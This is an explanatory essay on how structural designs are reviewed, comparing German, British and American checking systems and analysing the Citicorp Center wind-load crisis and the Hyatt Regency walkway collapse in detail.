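# Design review failures in structural disasters, and what they imply for designs that reviewers cannot understand

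## How a structural design is checked before it is built

A structural design is the set of decisions that determine whether a building or bridge is stable, including what loads it must carry, how those loads reach the ground, and how large each part must be. Design review is any examination of such a design, by people or software, to find errors before construction or use. Most countries require some form of it. Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues (2019), in *Practical examples of successful design review*, name human error as the major cause of structural collapse and design review as the most effective way to remove such errors from a design.

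Yet some fatal flaws have passed every review, including the one that caused two walkways to collapse in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981. Any trained engineer could follow these designs. How the flaws got through matters for ordinary buildings, and it matters more for designs that work in ways no reviewer can explain, because reviewers have less basis for judging them.

### From sketch to site

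Suppose an architect wants a small viewing platform that hangs from the roof of an open-sided market hall on four steel rods. A structural engineer first decides what will hold it up. People press on the floor, the floor presses on its beams, the beams pull on the rods and the rods pull on the roof, whose columns pass the force down to the foundations and the soil. Every link in this chain, called the load path, must carry the load, including those that nobody draws at first, such as the nut at the bottom of each rod. At this stage the check is mostly conversation, in which the architect might object to a column or a senior engineer might dislike the scheme.

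The engineer next works out the loads. The building code gives minimum figures for crowds, snow and wind, and the engineer adds the weight of the structure and any loads peculiar to this building. Because these loads don't all act at once, the engineer groups them into load cases, each a combination of forces the structure must withstand. One case might be a full crowd on a still day. Another might be wind lifting the empty platform from below, which is dangerous because a thin rod can carry a lot of tension but very little compression. The reviewer has to look for loads missing from the list, which is harder than checking the ones on it.

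The analysis then gives the force in every part under each load case. Engineers can calculate the forces in four rods by hand, but for a tower or an oil platform they use finite element analysis, a computer calculation that divides the structure into many small pieces and solves for the forces in each. The engineer then chooses the sizes of the beams, columns and rods, and a colleague may check the calculation. The connections between the parts come last and often get less attention. American engineers commonly leave the details of steel connections to the fabricator, the company that cuts and drills the steel, so the person who sized a rod and the person who designs its end may work for different firms.

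In the United States, the engineer of record is the licensed engineer legally responsible for the structural design. This engineer seals the finished drawings, which then go to the city for a permit. A city examiner compares them with the code but does not usually repeat the calculations. The fabricator then prepares shop drawings, which show in detail the parts it will make, and sends them to the engineer of record for approval, so the designer becomes the reviewer late in the job. The usual approval stamp covers general agreement with the design, not every dimension.

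Finally, inspectors compare the work on site with the drawings. This check is separate from design review, and neither can replace the other. In July 2026 two columns buckled in the former Pfizer headquarters in Manhattan, which a developer was converting into apartments. Engineers said that the columns appeared to lack reinforcing plates that the plans called for, according to The Real Deal's *Engineers blame lack of steel reinforcement on Pfizer HQ structural failure* (2026). A private inspection agency hired by the developer had certified bolting, welding and the stability of other alterations on the project, the same outlet reported in *Pfizer building inspector, subcontractor’s violations face scrutiny as probes proceed* (2026). The project's structural engineer maintained that workers never installed the steel on three floors, but the city had not determined the cause by the end of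 the month, Brand (2026) wrote in *NYC officials order structural review at building next to buckled Midtown highrise*. If the engineer is right, reviewing the drawings would not have revealed the problem, because the plates were missing only from the building.

### Demand, capacity and the safety factor

The basic check of a structural design compares the demand on each part, which is the force it must carry, with its capacity, which is the force it can carry. The design is inadequate wherever demand exceeds capacity.

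Say the platform measures 4 metres by 3. Its floor and beams weigh 24 kilonewtons (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms), and the engineer allows 60 for a dense crowd. That makes 84, or 21 for each rod if the load spreads evenly. The engineer does not size the rod for 21, however. With factors common in American practice, the weight of the structure counts 1.2 times and the crowd 1.6 times, because crowds vary more than steel beams do:

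1.2 × 24 + 1.6 × 60 = 124.8 kilonewtons, or 31.2 per rod.

A rod of ordinary steel with a cross-section of 140 square millimetres begins to stretch permanently at 35 kilonewtons. The engineer counts on only 90 percent of that, or 31.5 kilonewtons, in case the steel is weaker than specified. This exceeds the required 31.2 kilonewtons, so the rod passes. Its nominal strength is 1.67 times the load the engineer expects, even though it passes the check by only 0.3 kilonewtons.

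*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) explains that the margin such factors provide covers variation in the loads, materials and dimensions, and the inexactness of the engineer's models, but not human error. Suppose the owner also plans to hang a water tank under the platform, weighing 60 kilonewtons when full, and the engineer forgets to include it. The total load is now 144 kilonewtons and each rod must carry 36, which is more than the 35 it can bear. The rods are overloaded even though the steel meets its specification and the crowd is no larger than expected, because the forgotten tank has used up a margin that was not sized for it.

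A forgotten sign of 20 kilonewtons would have done no harm, since each rod would then carry 26. Safety factors therefore absorb some mistakes, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't affect how often people make mistakes or how big the mistakes are. Ren and colleagues quote an earlier author, Allen, who judged safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Somebody has to notice that the tank was left out, because a reviewer who repeats the arithmetic from the same list of loads will get 31.2 again and approve the rod.

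### Who does the checking

The cheapest review is the self-check, in which designers go over their own work. It will catch a misplaced decimal point but is much worse at catching an omitted load, such as a tank, because a designer who did not think of the load the first time will probably not think of it when checking. A colleague sees the work afresh but shares the designer's office habits, software and deadline. An outside firm has fewer of these in common with the designer, though it may well depend on the same client for its fee. A review is independent only if the reviewer had no part in producing the design. A public authority, unlike the other reviewers, can refuse the permit, but its staff may check only the methods and documents, not the numbers.

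Countries combine these checks differently, and they differ most over who picks the checker.

In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, checks the structural design of some buildings on behalf of the building authority. Checking engineers are private engineers recognised by the state. Each state adapts its rules from a model published by the Bauministerkonferenz, the conference of state building ministers, called the *Muster-Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständigen nach § 85 Abs. 2 MBO* (2012). Under the model, candidates need an engineering degree, at least ten years of practice (five of them spent preparing stability calculations) and a record of above-average ability. They must then pass an examination, which they may retake only twice. Checking engineers may not take a job on which they, their staff or their partners have already worked. They check that the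 stability calculations are complete and correct, and afterwards supervise construction. They may limit this supervision to spot checks if these give enough insight into the work.

Bavaria limits the client's influence over the check. In its December 2025 circular *Erteilung von Prüfaufträgen*, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr (2025) reminded local authorities of the rules for special buildings, a legal class that includes high-rises and large assembly halls. Unless the authority checks the design itself, it alone chooses the checking engineer, regardless of what the client or the client's designers prefer. A report that the client commissioned beforehand is invalid. The law fixes the fee, and checking engineers are not allowed to answer a client seeking the lowest price.

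Not every German building gets this full check. For some projects, the client hires a state-recognised expert directly, under private law. In Hesse, simple, low buildings that meet a list of criteria get no second check, and the authority does not look at the calculations, according to *Arbeitshilfen NBVO*, a guide that follows the state's building code of October 2025. *Challenges when enhancing the infrastructure* (2021), a conference paper with contributors from the checking engineers' association, describes the full check as often "the last line of defence" and attributes this to fragmented design work, complex software and time pressure. Those contributors have an interest in stressing the check's importance, but their account still suggests that the earlier safeguards are unreliable.

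**Britain.** The British approach is to grade the check by the difficulty of the structure. The clearest case is the procedure for bridges, retaining walls and gantries on main roads (ordinary buildings come under separate rules). It dates from the early 1970s, when bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during erection. The ministry responded by keeping its own staff on design criteria and methods, leaving the computations to others and demanding a certificate of independent check. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), which a newer version had replaced by April 2026, has four categories:

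| Category | Typical structure | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard design, single span under 5 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 1 | Standard design, single span from 5 m to under 20 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 2 | Whatever fits no other category | A separate team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Span over 50 m, novel features, or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A separate organisation, which the designer proposes and the authority accepts |

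For all but the simplest structures, the designer normally begins with an "approval in principle", a document that fixes the loads, standards and methods. The checker agrees to it and the authority signs it before detailed design starts. Any calculations the designer sends with it are not read. The checker must then build a separate analytical model and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, although the two may confer to make sure their results are comparable. This protects well against arithmetic errors, but less well against a load missing from the approval in principle, because the designer and checker have both agreed to that document. The checker has a duty to report anything in it that needs to change, but can report an omission only after noticing it.

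**The United States.** The American system relies on the engineer of record. Peer review, in which a second firm examines the design, is required only for some structures, and the rules vary from place to place. New York City introduced its requirement in its 2008 building code, according to *Structural Peer Review Practice in New York City* (2018). Architectural Record reported that the city limited the requirement to certain kinds of building to satisfy developers. The NYC Buildings Department's *Buildings Bulletin 2015-031* (2015) lists these kinds, which include buildings taller than 600 feet or larger than a million square feet, very slender buildings, and buildings over seven storeys in which a single column supports more than 15 percent of the building's area.

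The rule has some force where it applies. The department will not approve the drawings without a report that accepts the design, and it disregards an acceptance that comes with exceptions. The reviewer may have no financial interest in the project. But the engineer under review must find the reviewer's qualifications acceptable, which would not happen in Munich. That engineer also decides which design changes made after approval are substantial enough to go back to the reviewer.

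Most buildings never reach the thresholds for mandatory peer review. The Pfizer tower, at about 430 feet and 667,000 square feet, fell below them even though the developer was adding or enlarging 14 floors on a 66-year-old frame. *Buckled Midtown tower's plans weren't peer reviewed* (Brand and Wuthmann, 2026) reports that some engineers thought a project like this should have had a peer review, which one estimated would cost $100,000 to $200,000. Others cautioned that it was too early to say whether a review would have helped. After the failure, the city ordered peer reviews of the tower and the developer's building next door.

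On paper, the German system does the most to keep clients from influencing the checker, and the British system does the most to make the checker work from scratch, but neither ensures that anyone notices the tank. Engineers have mostly had the knowledge they needed. According to Ren and colleagues, the Bragg Report, from a 1970s British inquiry into the temporary supports that builders use, attributed hardly any failures to problems beyond the technology of the day. They add that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error, but they object that investigators tend to stop there without asking why competent people acted as they did. The objection applies to reviewers as much as to designers, and it raises the question of why these checks missed hazards that an engineer could have found with ordinary methods.

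## Checking the loads: the Citicorp Center

A reviewer can't check every load case because there are too many. Wind can come from any direction, and even 36 directions, each with the building full or empty and with or without snow on the roof, make 144 cases. Engineers therefore calculate only the cases that govern, meaning those that produce the largest force in some part. To find them, they start with the cases in the building code and any peculiar to the building, then strike out those they expect to be milder than another on the list. A reviewer does the same and compares the result with the designer's list.

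Engineers strike out load cases based on their judgement of how the structure works, and they often leave no record of doing so. As with the forgotten water tank, repeating the arithmetic will not reveal a missing case, so the reviewer has to think of it independently. This is especially hard when engineers can safely ignore the case in most buildings, and harder still when the reason for ignoring it applies to only some parts of the structure or stops applying after a late change.

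The best-known example is the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey bank headquarters in Manhattan. In 1978, a year after its completion, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a diagonal wind could blow it down. Welders strengthened it at night while the public knew nothing of the danger. For decades engineers believed that LeMessurier had overlooked a critical load case and caught the mistake in time. In 2019 four engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recalculated the wind forces and found that diagonal winds load the building less than head-on winds do, so the alarm may have been false.

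### A tower on mid-side columns

*LeMessurier Stands Tall*, an ethics case study for architects (Vardaro, 2016), reports that St. Peter's Lutheran Church sold its corner of the site on condition that a new church be built there, with none of the tower's columns passing through it. To meet that condition, LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, raised the tower on four 114-foot columns, one under the middle of each side instead of at the corners. A fifth column supports the core. The tower's corners extend 72 feet past the columns, with no columns beneath them.

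Steel braces behind the cladding carry the load from the corners back to the middle. They form V shapes, or chevrons, each eight storeys high and made of two braces. Each of the four faces has six chevrons, one per tier, for a total of 48 braces. According to the NIST study, *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019), the braces deliver half the building's weight, and all of the wind's overturning effect, to "mast" columns that run up the middle of each face. The corner columns stop at the top of each tier, which made the frame easier to calculate by hand.

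Because the corner columns stop, each brace responds to wind along both axes of the building. Wind from the north pulls on one of the two braces in a west-face chevron and pushes on the other. Wind from the west pulls on both because it tends to lift the whole west side. In a northwest wind, the two pulls add up in one brace, while the pull and the push cancel in the other. Wind from the north loads the north and south main columns, and wind from the west loads the other two, so a diagonal wind adds nothing to the load on the worst-loaded column. An engineer thinking about the columns could therefore dismiss diagonal winds and miss the added load on the braces.

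The frame was also light, weighing 25,000 tons compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building, according to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the affair public. To reduce the sway, LeMessurier installed a tuned mass damper near the top, a concrete block of about 400 tons that slides on oil and moves against the building's motion. The damper was there for the tenants' comfort and needed electricity to work.

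### The code's face winds and the change to bolts

New York's 1970 code set wind pressures that rose from 20 pounds per square foot near the ground to 35 above 600 feet, according to NIST's *Blown Away*. Park and colleagues read the code as allowing the designer of a square building to apply these pressures only at right angles to a face. Until late 1968 the city had required frames to resist wind "from any direction", as Kremer (2002) found in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*. One engineer told him that the requirement was still implicit afterwards. Leaving out diagonal winds would not matter in most buildings, because a frame that resists head-on winds can typically resist diagonal ones too, according to Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower how failure was averted*. A city examiner who compared the drawings with the code would have found nothing missing.

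Accounts differ on whether the engineers forgot diagonal winds or considered and dismissed them. LeMessurier said that he calculated their effects only after the tower was occupied. Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's main office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Kremer that LeMessurier studied them early and concluded that they did not govern the design. Stanley Goldstein, the partner in charge of the New York office, said that engineers always considered diagonal winds for tall buildings, and that the unusual structure "made it seem obvious" that the tower could withstand them if it could withstand head-on winds. These are recollections from decades later, and the people involved had reputations to protect. If McNamara and Goldstein are right, a reviewer would have had to ask for the numbers, not just whether the engineers had considered diagonal winds.

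The construction drawings called for welds at five joints along each brace. These were full-penetration welds, which fuse two pieces of steel through their whole thickness and make the joint as strong as the brace. The fabricator, Bethlehem Steel, offered Citicorp a credit of $250,000 if it could use bolts. LeMessurier's New York office, a joint venture with another firm, accepted on 1 August 1974, by Morgenstern's account. The engineers sent Bethlehem the force at each joint, Bethlehem chose the bolts and produced shop drawings, and the engineers approved them. (A fabricator's late change to a connection also figures in the Hyatt Regency collapse.)

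Bolts were a normal choice, but they made it more important for the list of load cases to be complete. A joint as strong as the brace can carry any force the brace can, including one nobody calculated. Fabricators choose bolts for a specified force, so a bolted joint may be too weak if whoever specified that force missed the worst case.

LeMessurier told Morgenstern that he learned of the bolts only in May 1978, when a bidder for another project objected to the cost of welding and LeMessurier called New York to ask how the Citicorp welds had gone. But McNamara told Kremer that he had taken the proposal to LeMessurier himself, and that the Cambridge office approved the idea while New York approved the details.

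### Two students

Two students, unknown to each other, asked about the tower in 1978, and later accounts often merged them into one.

While Diane Hartley was at Princeton writing a thesis on the building, Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in LeMessurier's New York office, sent her plans and calculations. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* includes her account of noticing that the calculations lacked a second engineer's initials, the usual sign of a check. Her own figures showed higher stresses in diagonal winds than in head-on ones. Weinstein promised to send the firm's calculations for diagonal winds, but she never received them, and he assured her that the building was safe. The detail about the initials comes from her memory, but her thesis contains both her result and his reassurance. In his comments, her adviser, David Billington, noted the inconsistency.

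Lee DeCarolis, a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology whose professor thought the columns were in the wrong place, phoned LeMessurier directly. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis recalls that LeMessurier called back after a meeting and talked for about 15 minutes, which matches the call described in Morgenstern's article. DeCarolis knew nothing about diagonal winds or bolts. Vardaro writes that LeMessurier died in 2007 without making clear how much he had heard about Hartley's exchange.

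The call led LeMessurier to prepare a lecture on the tower for his students at Harvard, for which he calculated the forces that a diagonal wind would put on its braces. By his own account, he was surprised to find 40 percent more force in four of the eight braces in each tier. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2017) gives 41 percent and suggests that he had studied the problem before the call, which fits McNamara's version better than LeMessurier's. On 24 July he flew to New York and found that his office had considered only head-on winds when calculating the forces on the bolts.

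### What the joints had to carry

The 40 percent comes from geometry. Suppose a wind force F along either axis of the tower produces a tension T in a certain brace. A diagonal force of the same size is equivalent to two forces of 0.71F, one along each axis. Each produces a tension of 0.71T in the brace, and where the two add, the brace carries 1.41T, or 41 percent more.

The effect on the joints is larger because gravity helps to hold them together. The weight of the building compresses the brace while the wind stretches it, and the joint must resist only the difference. If a head-on wind produces a tension of 100 and gravity a compression of 75, the joint carries 25. A diagonal wind raises the tension to 140 while the compression stays at 75, so the joint carries 65. These numbers are illustrative, but they reproduce the published increase of 160 percent. The percentage increase is greater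 when gravity cancels more of the wind tension. If gravity cancelled 80 percent of the head-on tension instead of 75, the diagonal wind would triple the load on the joint.

Engineers knew about this leverage, so the American Institute of Steel Construction's specification let them subtract only three-quarters of the gravity force when they sized joints in columns. LeMessurier found that his office had classed the braces as trusses, to which this rule did not apply, and had subtracted the full gravity force. Vardaro gives figures from a 2010 account by Vanessa Rodriguez of Penn State, in kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). The numbers are so round that they may come from a worked example rather than an actual joint. The two lower rows apply LeMessurier's 40 percent to them.

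| Case | Wind tension | Gravity subtracted | Joint must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on wind, all gravity subtracted | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Head-on wind, three-quarters subtracted | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Diagonal wind, all gravity subtracted | 2,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Diagonal wind, three-quarters subtracted | 2,800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

At 100 kips per bolt, the office provided four bolts where the column rule required eight. That shortage did not depend on the wind's direction. If LeMessurier was also right about diagonal winds, the rule required sixteen.

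### The secret repair

On 26 July LeMessurier visited Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Ontario had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel during the design. Davenport's team told him that the increase could exceed 40 percent in a real storm, because the building would vibrate. LeMessurier took their figures to his summer house in Maine and went through them joint by joint. He concluded that the weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor, that its failure would bring down the tower, and that a storm strong enough to break it had a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in any year, which gives nearly even odds within ten years. With the damper working, he put the yearly chance at 1 in 55, but a storm could cut off the damper's power.

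These odds are LeMessurier's own. Morgenstern took them from interviews and from "Project SERENE", a confidential 30-page report that LeMessurier wrote about the episode. Some retellings are more definite than his account. Vardaro writes that a diagonal wind of 70 miles per hour would have toppled the tower, but in Morgenstern's account LeMessurier refused to give the insurers' lawyers a single wind speed because direction and duration also mattered.

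LeMessurier told his insurers, then Stubbins, and on 2 August the bank. The lawyers brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center and who came closest to being an independent reviewer. Robertson refused to count the damper as a safety device and insisted on re-examining the rest of the frame. He had suspected the floors, but tests found them sound. He did order extra bracing above the fourteenth storey. Welders covered more than 200 joints with steel plates two inches thick, working from eight in the evening until four in the morning. On 1 September Hurricane Ella headed for New York, then turned out to sea. The welders finished in October. LeMessurier estimated that the tower could then survive a 700-year storm without its damper.

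City officials learned the truth on 8 August and worked with the Red Cross on plans to evacuate the area if high winds threatened. The press release given to the public said that the bank's engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". A newspaper strike began before a New York Times reporter could speak to LeMessurier. Kremer traced the misleading statements in newspapers and the trade press of August 1978, so this part of the story does not rely on memory. LeMessurier later called what the public heard "white lies". In April 1995, the month before Morgenstern's article appeared, he discussed the tower at length before the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) without mentioning the crisis.

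Secrecy prevented a panic in the neighbourhood, but it also kept other engineers from checking the warning about the building. Robertson and Davenport examined the warning in the summer of 1978, under great pressure. Nobody outside the group could question it for the next 17 years, and the wind-tunnel report stayed confidential even longer.

### The recalculation

Park and colleagues began without that report, using measurements that Tokyo Polytechnic University had made on a square model of similar proportions. Sensors at 500 points had recorded the pressure on the model 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. Park and colleagues scaled these pressures to a wind of about 100 miles per hour at the roof and applied them, instant by instant, to a computer model of a building like the Citicorp Center. They then compared the largest forces from four head-on wind directions with the largest from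 four diagonal ones. They rated each part by a demand-to-capacity index, which reaches 1 when the part is at its limit.

| Peak effect | Head-on wind | Diagonal wind |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment in the direction of the wind (billion newton-metres) | 5.35 | 4.31 |
| Overturning moment across the wind (billion newton-metres) | 6.01 | 2.90 |
| Force in the east leg (million newtons) | 104 | 74 |
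| Demand-to-capacity index, most heavily loaded brace | 0.82 | 0.61 |

An overturning moment is the force of the wind multiplied by the height above the base at which it acts. In diagonal winds, the forces in the legs were 20 to 30 percent lower, and the indexes for the braces were about a quarter lower.

The geometry behind the 41 percent figure is sound, but it leaves out the sideways load from a head-on wind. As the wind passes a tower, swirls of air break away from alternate sides and shake it sideways. In the NIST figures, the moment from this shaking is larger than the moment from the backward push. A head-on wind therefore loads the braces along both axes, as a diagonal wind does.

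The published moments allow a rough check. A brace that responds equally to both axes is loaded by the sum of the moments about them. The diagonal wind's moment of 4.31 splits into about 3.05 on each axis, for a sum of 6.1. At its worst instant, the head-on wind produces 6.01 sideways and roughly 2.7 backwards, for a sum of 8.7. Without the sideways shaking, the head-on sum would be 5.35, and the diagonal wind would be worse. LeMessurier seems to have been right about how the braces combine forces, but he was comparing the diagonal wind with a head-on wind that pushed in only one direction.

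So the result depends heavily on the sideways shaking, but the Tokyo model stood alone in open terrain, while the real tower stands among others that can weaken or strengthen the swirls. Park and colleagues say they could not tell how these neighbours would affect their conclusion. They also lacked a complete set of drawings, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves and adjusted them until every part passed a modern standard. Their indexes below 1 are therefore no evidence that the real braces were strong enough, or that the bolts were, since the model did not include them. The study's one load combination also multiplies the building's weight by 1.2 and adds the weight of its contents. This tests a column severely, but a joint in tension is most at risk when the weight holding it together is smallest.

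Dat Duthinh, one of the four, later obtained the 1975 wind-tunnel report. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* (2020), Duthinh notes that the original tests did include the surrounding buildings. LeMessurier had said in a 1995 lecture that head-on winds produced the higher overturning moments in those tests. Duthinh thinks the alarm arose in the next step. In the lecture, LeMessurier showed a sketch in which a diagonal wind doubled the force in some braces. Getting a doubling rather than a 41 percent increase requires applying the full head-on load to two faces at once, as if both loads were steady and peaked together, which doesn't happen in gusts. The engineers needed a shortcut like this because the computers of the time could not calculate the force in each brace at each instant.

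This explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction from a lecture sketch, and Duthinh finds it surprising that Davenport, who had developed methods for handling random gusts, did not prevent the mistake. One of Duthinh's supporting points, that current American rules apply 75 percent of the load on each axis when both loads act together, is also weaker than it looks. A brace that adds the two equally would still carry 150 percent of the load from one direction, which is less than the doubling in the sketch but more than the 141 percent that the geometry gives.

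Recent accounts still tell the older story despite the recalculation. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025) retells the crisis in detail. According to Marani's *'The Great Miscalculation' Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (2025), Greenburg found a copy of Project SERENE in a Harvard archive. The document makes LeMessurier's reasoning easier to examine, though it remains his own account. Marani treats the danger as real, and ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025) describes the original building as precarious. Neither review mentions the NIST work. Older evidence also supports their view. Kremer cites a 1995 trade-journal article about a letter in which Robertson's office implied that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had admitted. The tunnel tests and the recalculation make it likely that head-on winds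 governed the tower as a whole. The question is still open for the braces, and settling it would require the original measurements and the actual steel sizes.

### If the alarm was false

Reviewers can miss an error or report one that isn't there. A false alarm wastes money and time. Here the repair cost $4.3 million according to LeMessurier and $8 million according to the contractor, and LeMessurier's insurers paid $2 million of it. The repair was still a sensible decision given what he knew, and he could not wait for better computers to check his calculation. Even if he had given that calculation only one chance in ten of being right, the yearly risk of collapse without the damper would have been about 1 in 160, in a tower full of office workers.

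The recalculation also means that Weinstein may have been right when he told Hartley the building could take a diagonal wind. But he sent her no calculation to check. She deferred to him because he was an engineer and she was an undergraduate, and she would have had the same reason to defer if he had been wrong.

The bolts remain a problem whichever wind direction governs. According to NIST's post, if the tower had been safe in head-on winds, it would also have been safe in diagonal winds, with bolts or welds. LeMessurier's account implies that it was not safe in head-on winds, because the office had provided half the bolts that the column rule required. On Rodriguez's figures, the joints could just carry the expected head-on wind. A wind force 10 percent higher would have raised the load on the joint by 50 percent, from 400 kips to 600. The sideways shaking adds to the problem if the office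 took its forces from the code's table, which has no entry for it.

None of this proves that the tower would have fallen, since bolts are normally somewhat stronger than their rated capacity. The bolt shortage also depends on LeMessurier's view that the braces should have counted as columns, which his staff had not shared. But if he was right, the tower needed stronger joints, even though he had the wrong reason for looking at them. The fault was in the shop drawings that his side had approved. Vardaro writes that a local firm was responsible for reviewing the drawings, and that the engineers who should have reviewed them arguably never saw them.

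## Checking connections and late changes: the Hyatt Regency walkways

A reviewer with a complete list of loads must still trace each force through the connections between parts. The fabricator draws these connections and the engineer of record approves them, so each may believe the other has calculated their strength. This happened at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where the fabricator proposed a late change to make its work easier, as at the Citicorp Center. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two walkways fell onto a crowded dance in the lobby.

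The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reported 113 dead and 186 injured, the worst toll of any structural collapse in the United States up to then. Judge Smith's appeal ruling on the engineers' licences, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), gives 114 deaths, as later records generally do. The extra death is probably a victim who died of injuries after the Bureau finished counting. *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011), a web page by NIST, the Bureau's successor, still gives 113.

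### The walkways and their beams

The lobby was an atrium 50 feet high, with the hotel's 40-storey tower on one side and a block of restaurants and ballrooms on the other. Three walkways crossed the 117 feet between them. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung by itself a little to the east.

Each walkway was a thin concrete deck on two long lines of steel beams. Its ends rested on the buildings, and three crossbeams supported it in between. Each end of each crossbeam hung from a steel rod, so each walkway had six rods.

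Havens Steel, the fabricator, made each crossbeam from two steel channels, which are long pieces shaped in cross-section like a squared-off C. It placed the channels with their open sides facing each other and welded the edges together to form a hollow rectangular tube 8 inches deep, called a box beam. Near each end, a vertical hole ran through the welded seams at the top and bottom. The rod, an inch and a quarter thick, passed through this hole, and a nut and washer on the rod supported the beam from below.

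All the weight at that end of the beam therefore pressed down on one washer, and the washer pressed up on the thin steel along the seam. If the seam split, the steel on either side could fold back and let the nut through. Engineers usually prevent this with a bearing plate, which spreads the force over more of the beam, or with stiffeners, which brace its sides, but the Hyatt beams had neither.

### One rod or two

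In the original design, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam, with a nut under each beam. The arrangement was like two people hanging from one rope, one above the other. The top of the rope carries both people, but each pair of hands carries only one. If the lower person instead hangs from a second rope tied to the upper person's belt, the upper person's hands carry two people, while the loads on the top of the first rope and on the lower person's hands stay the same.

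Havens made the equivalent change to the walkways. The single rod needed a nut partway along it, which meant threading a great length of the rod so that the nut could get there. Havens proposed two shorter rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other ran from a new hole in that beam, four inches further in, down to the second floor.

By the Bureau's figures, one span of walkway, the stretch between two crossbeams, had a nominal weight of about 16,500 pounds. The design also had to allow for a crowd load of 100 pounds per square foot, which added 24,100 pounds. Each crossbeam supported half of the span on either side of it, equal to one full span, and split that load between its two ends. The design load at each end was therefore about 20,300 pounds, or 20.3 kips.

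| Design force (kips) | One rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between the second and fourth floors | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Rod between the fourth floor and the roof | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Connection at the second-floor beam | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Connection at the fourth-floor beam | 20.3 | 40.7 |

Only the last line differs between the two schemes. Someone who compared the rods would have found the same forces in both and might have concluded that the schemes were equivalent. The connection also looked much the same on paper, because Havens kept the nut and washer from the original detail.

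### Testing the connection

The connection's capacity was harder to determine than the load on it. The American Institute of Steel Construction's manual did not include the design, and the Bureau's engineers had no proven way to calculate its strength, so they built copies and pulled on them until they failed.

Most of the copies were short pieces of box beam with the two holes at one end. The engineers first pulled on the upper rod with a force equal to the weight of the fourth-floor walkway. They then increased the pull on both rods together, so that the load from below passed through the beam to the upper rod, as it had in the hotel. They didn't know exactly how Havens had made the originals, so they tried different welding methods, weld lengths, nuts and washers, and tested some pieces without a washer.

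In the pieces that failed most abruptly, the weld between the holes began to crack at 5 to 7.5 kips, and the sides of the beam visibly bulged at 10 to 12 kips. The beam reached its greatest load as the remaining weld broke, and then the bottom folded back around the nut. Strength rose in proportion to the area of the weld, and the welding method made little difference.

The Bureau's team also tested a box beam from the walkways. The three results fell in or near the range predicted from the copies, toward the stronger end. After measuring the welds in the debris, the team estimated that the six fourth-floor connections could each carry 18.2 to 19.3 kips, with an average of 18.6.

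The code implied a much higher figure. American steel design in the 1970s normally put the whole safety margin into one factor, which was at least 1.67 for this connection. The ultimate capacity, the load at which the connection would fail, should therefore have been at least 1.67 times the design force.

| Fourth-floor connection (kips) | One rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
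| Design force | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Ultimate capacity implied by the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated ultimate capacity | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Estimated capacity as a share of the code's figure | 60% | 27% |

When the walkways fell, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying an estimated 21.4 kips, or 31 percent of the 68 kips that the code implied. This percentage describes the load, but people sometimes mistake it for the connection's strength, as Smith does in a footnote.

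The people on the walkways accounted for only 2.5 of those 21.4 kips. A television crew had filmed the dance a few minutes earlier, and from the tape the Bureau's engineers estimated that at most 63 people were standing on the two walkways. At the average weight the engineers assumed, 63 people weigh about 10,000 pounds, which is 5 percent of the crowd load the design was supposed to allow for. Some witnesses had seen people dancing on the walkways, but even someone dropping hard onto their heels beside a rod would have raised its load by only about 1 percent.

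The walkways could barely support their own weight. At two of the six connections, the estimated weight of the structure alone exceeded the estimated capacity. But the walkways stood for a year, so these estimates must be slightly pessimistic, which also fits the tests on the salvaged beam. The Bureau concluded that the connection at the east end of the middle fourth-floor beam probably failed first. The other connections had no spare strength to carry its load, so the failure of any one connection would have brought down both walkways.

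### Why the change was not the only cause

The fourth-floor connection was inadequate even before the switch from one rod to two doubled the force on it, though many accounts blame the collapse on that switch. The third-floor walkway is the clearest evidence. It hung directly from the roof, with nothing below it, so the switch did not affect it. It had the same type of connection and was slightly wider, which made it heavier. By the Bureau's estimate, its connections had about 53 percent of the capacity that the code implied, compared with 60 percent for the other two walkways as originally designed.

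The original design would still have survived that evening. With continuous rods, the most heavily loaded connection would have carried about 11.5 kips, well below its capacity of 20.5 kips. With the full design crowd on the walkways, it would have carried 20.3 kips, leaving almost no margin.

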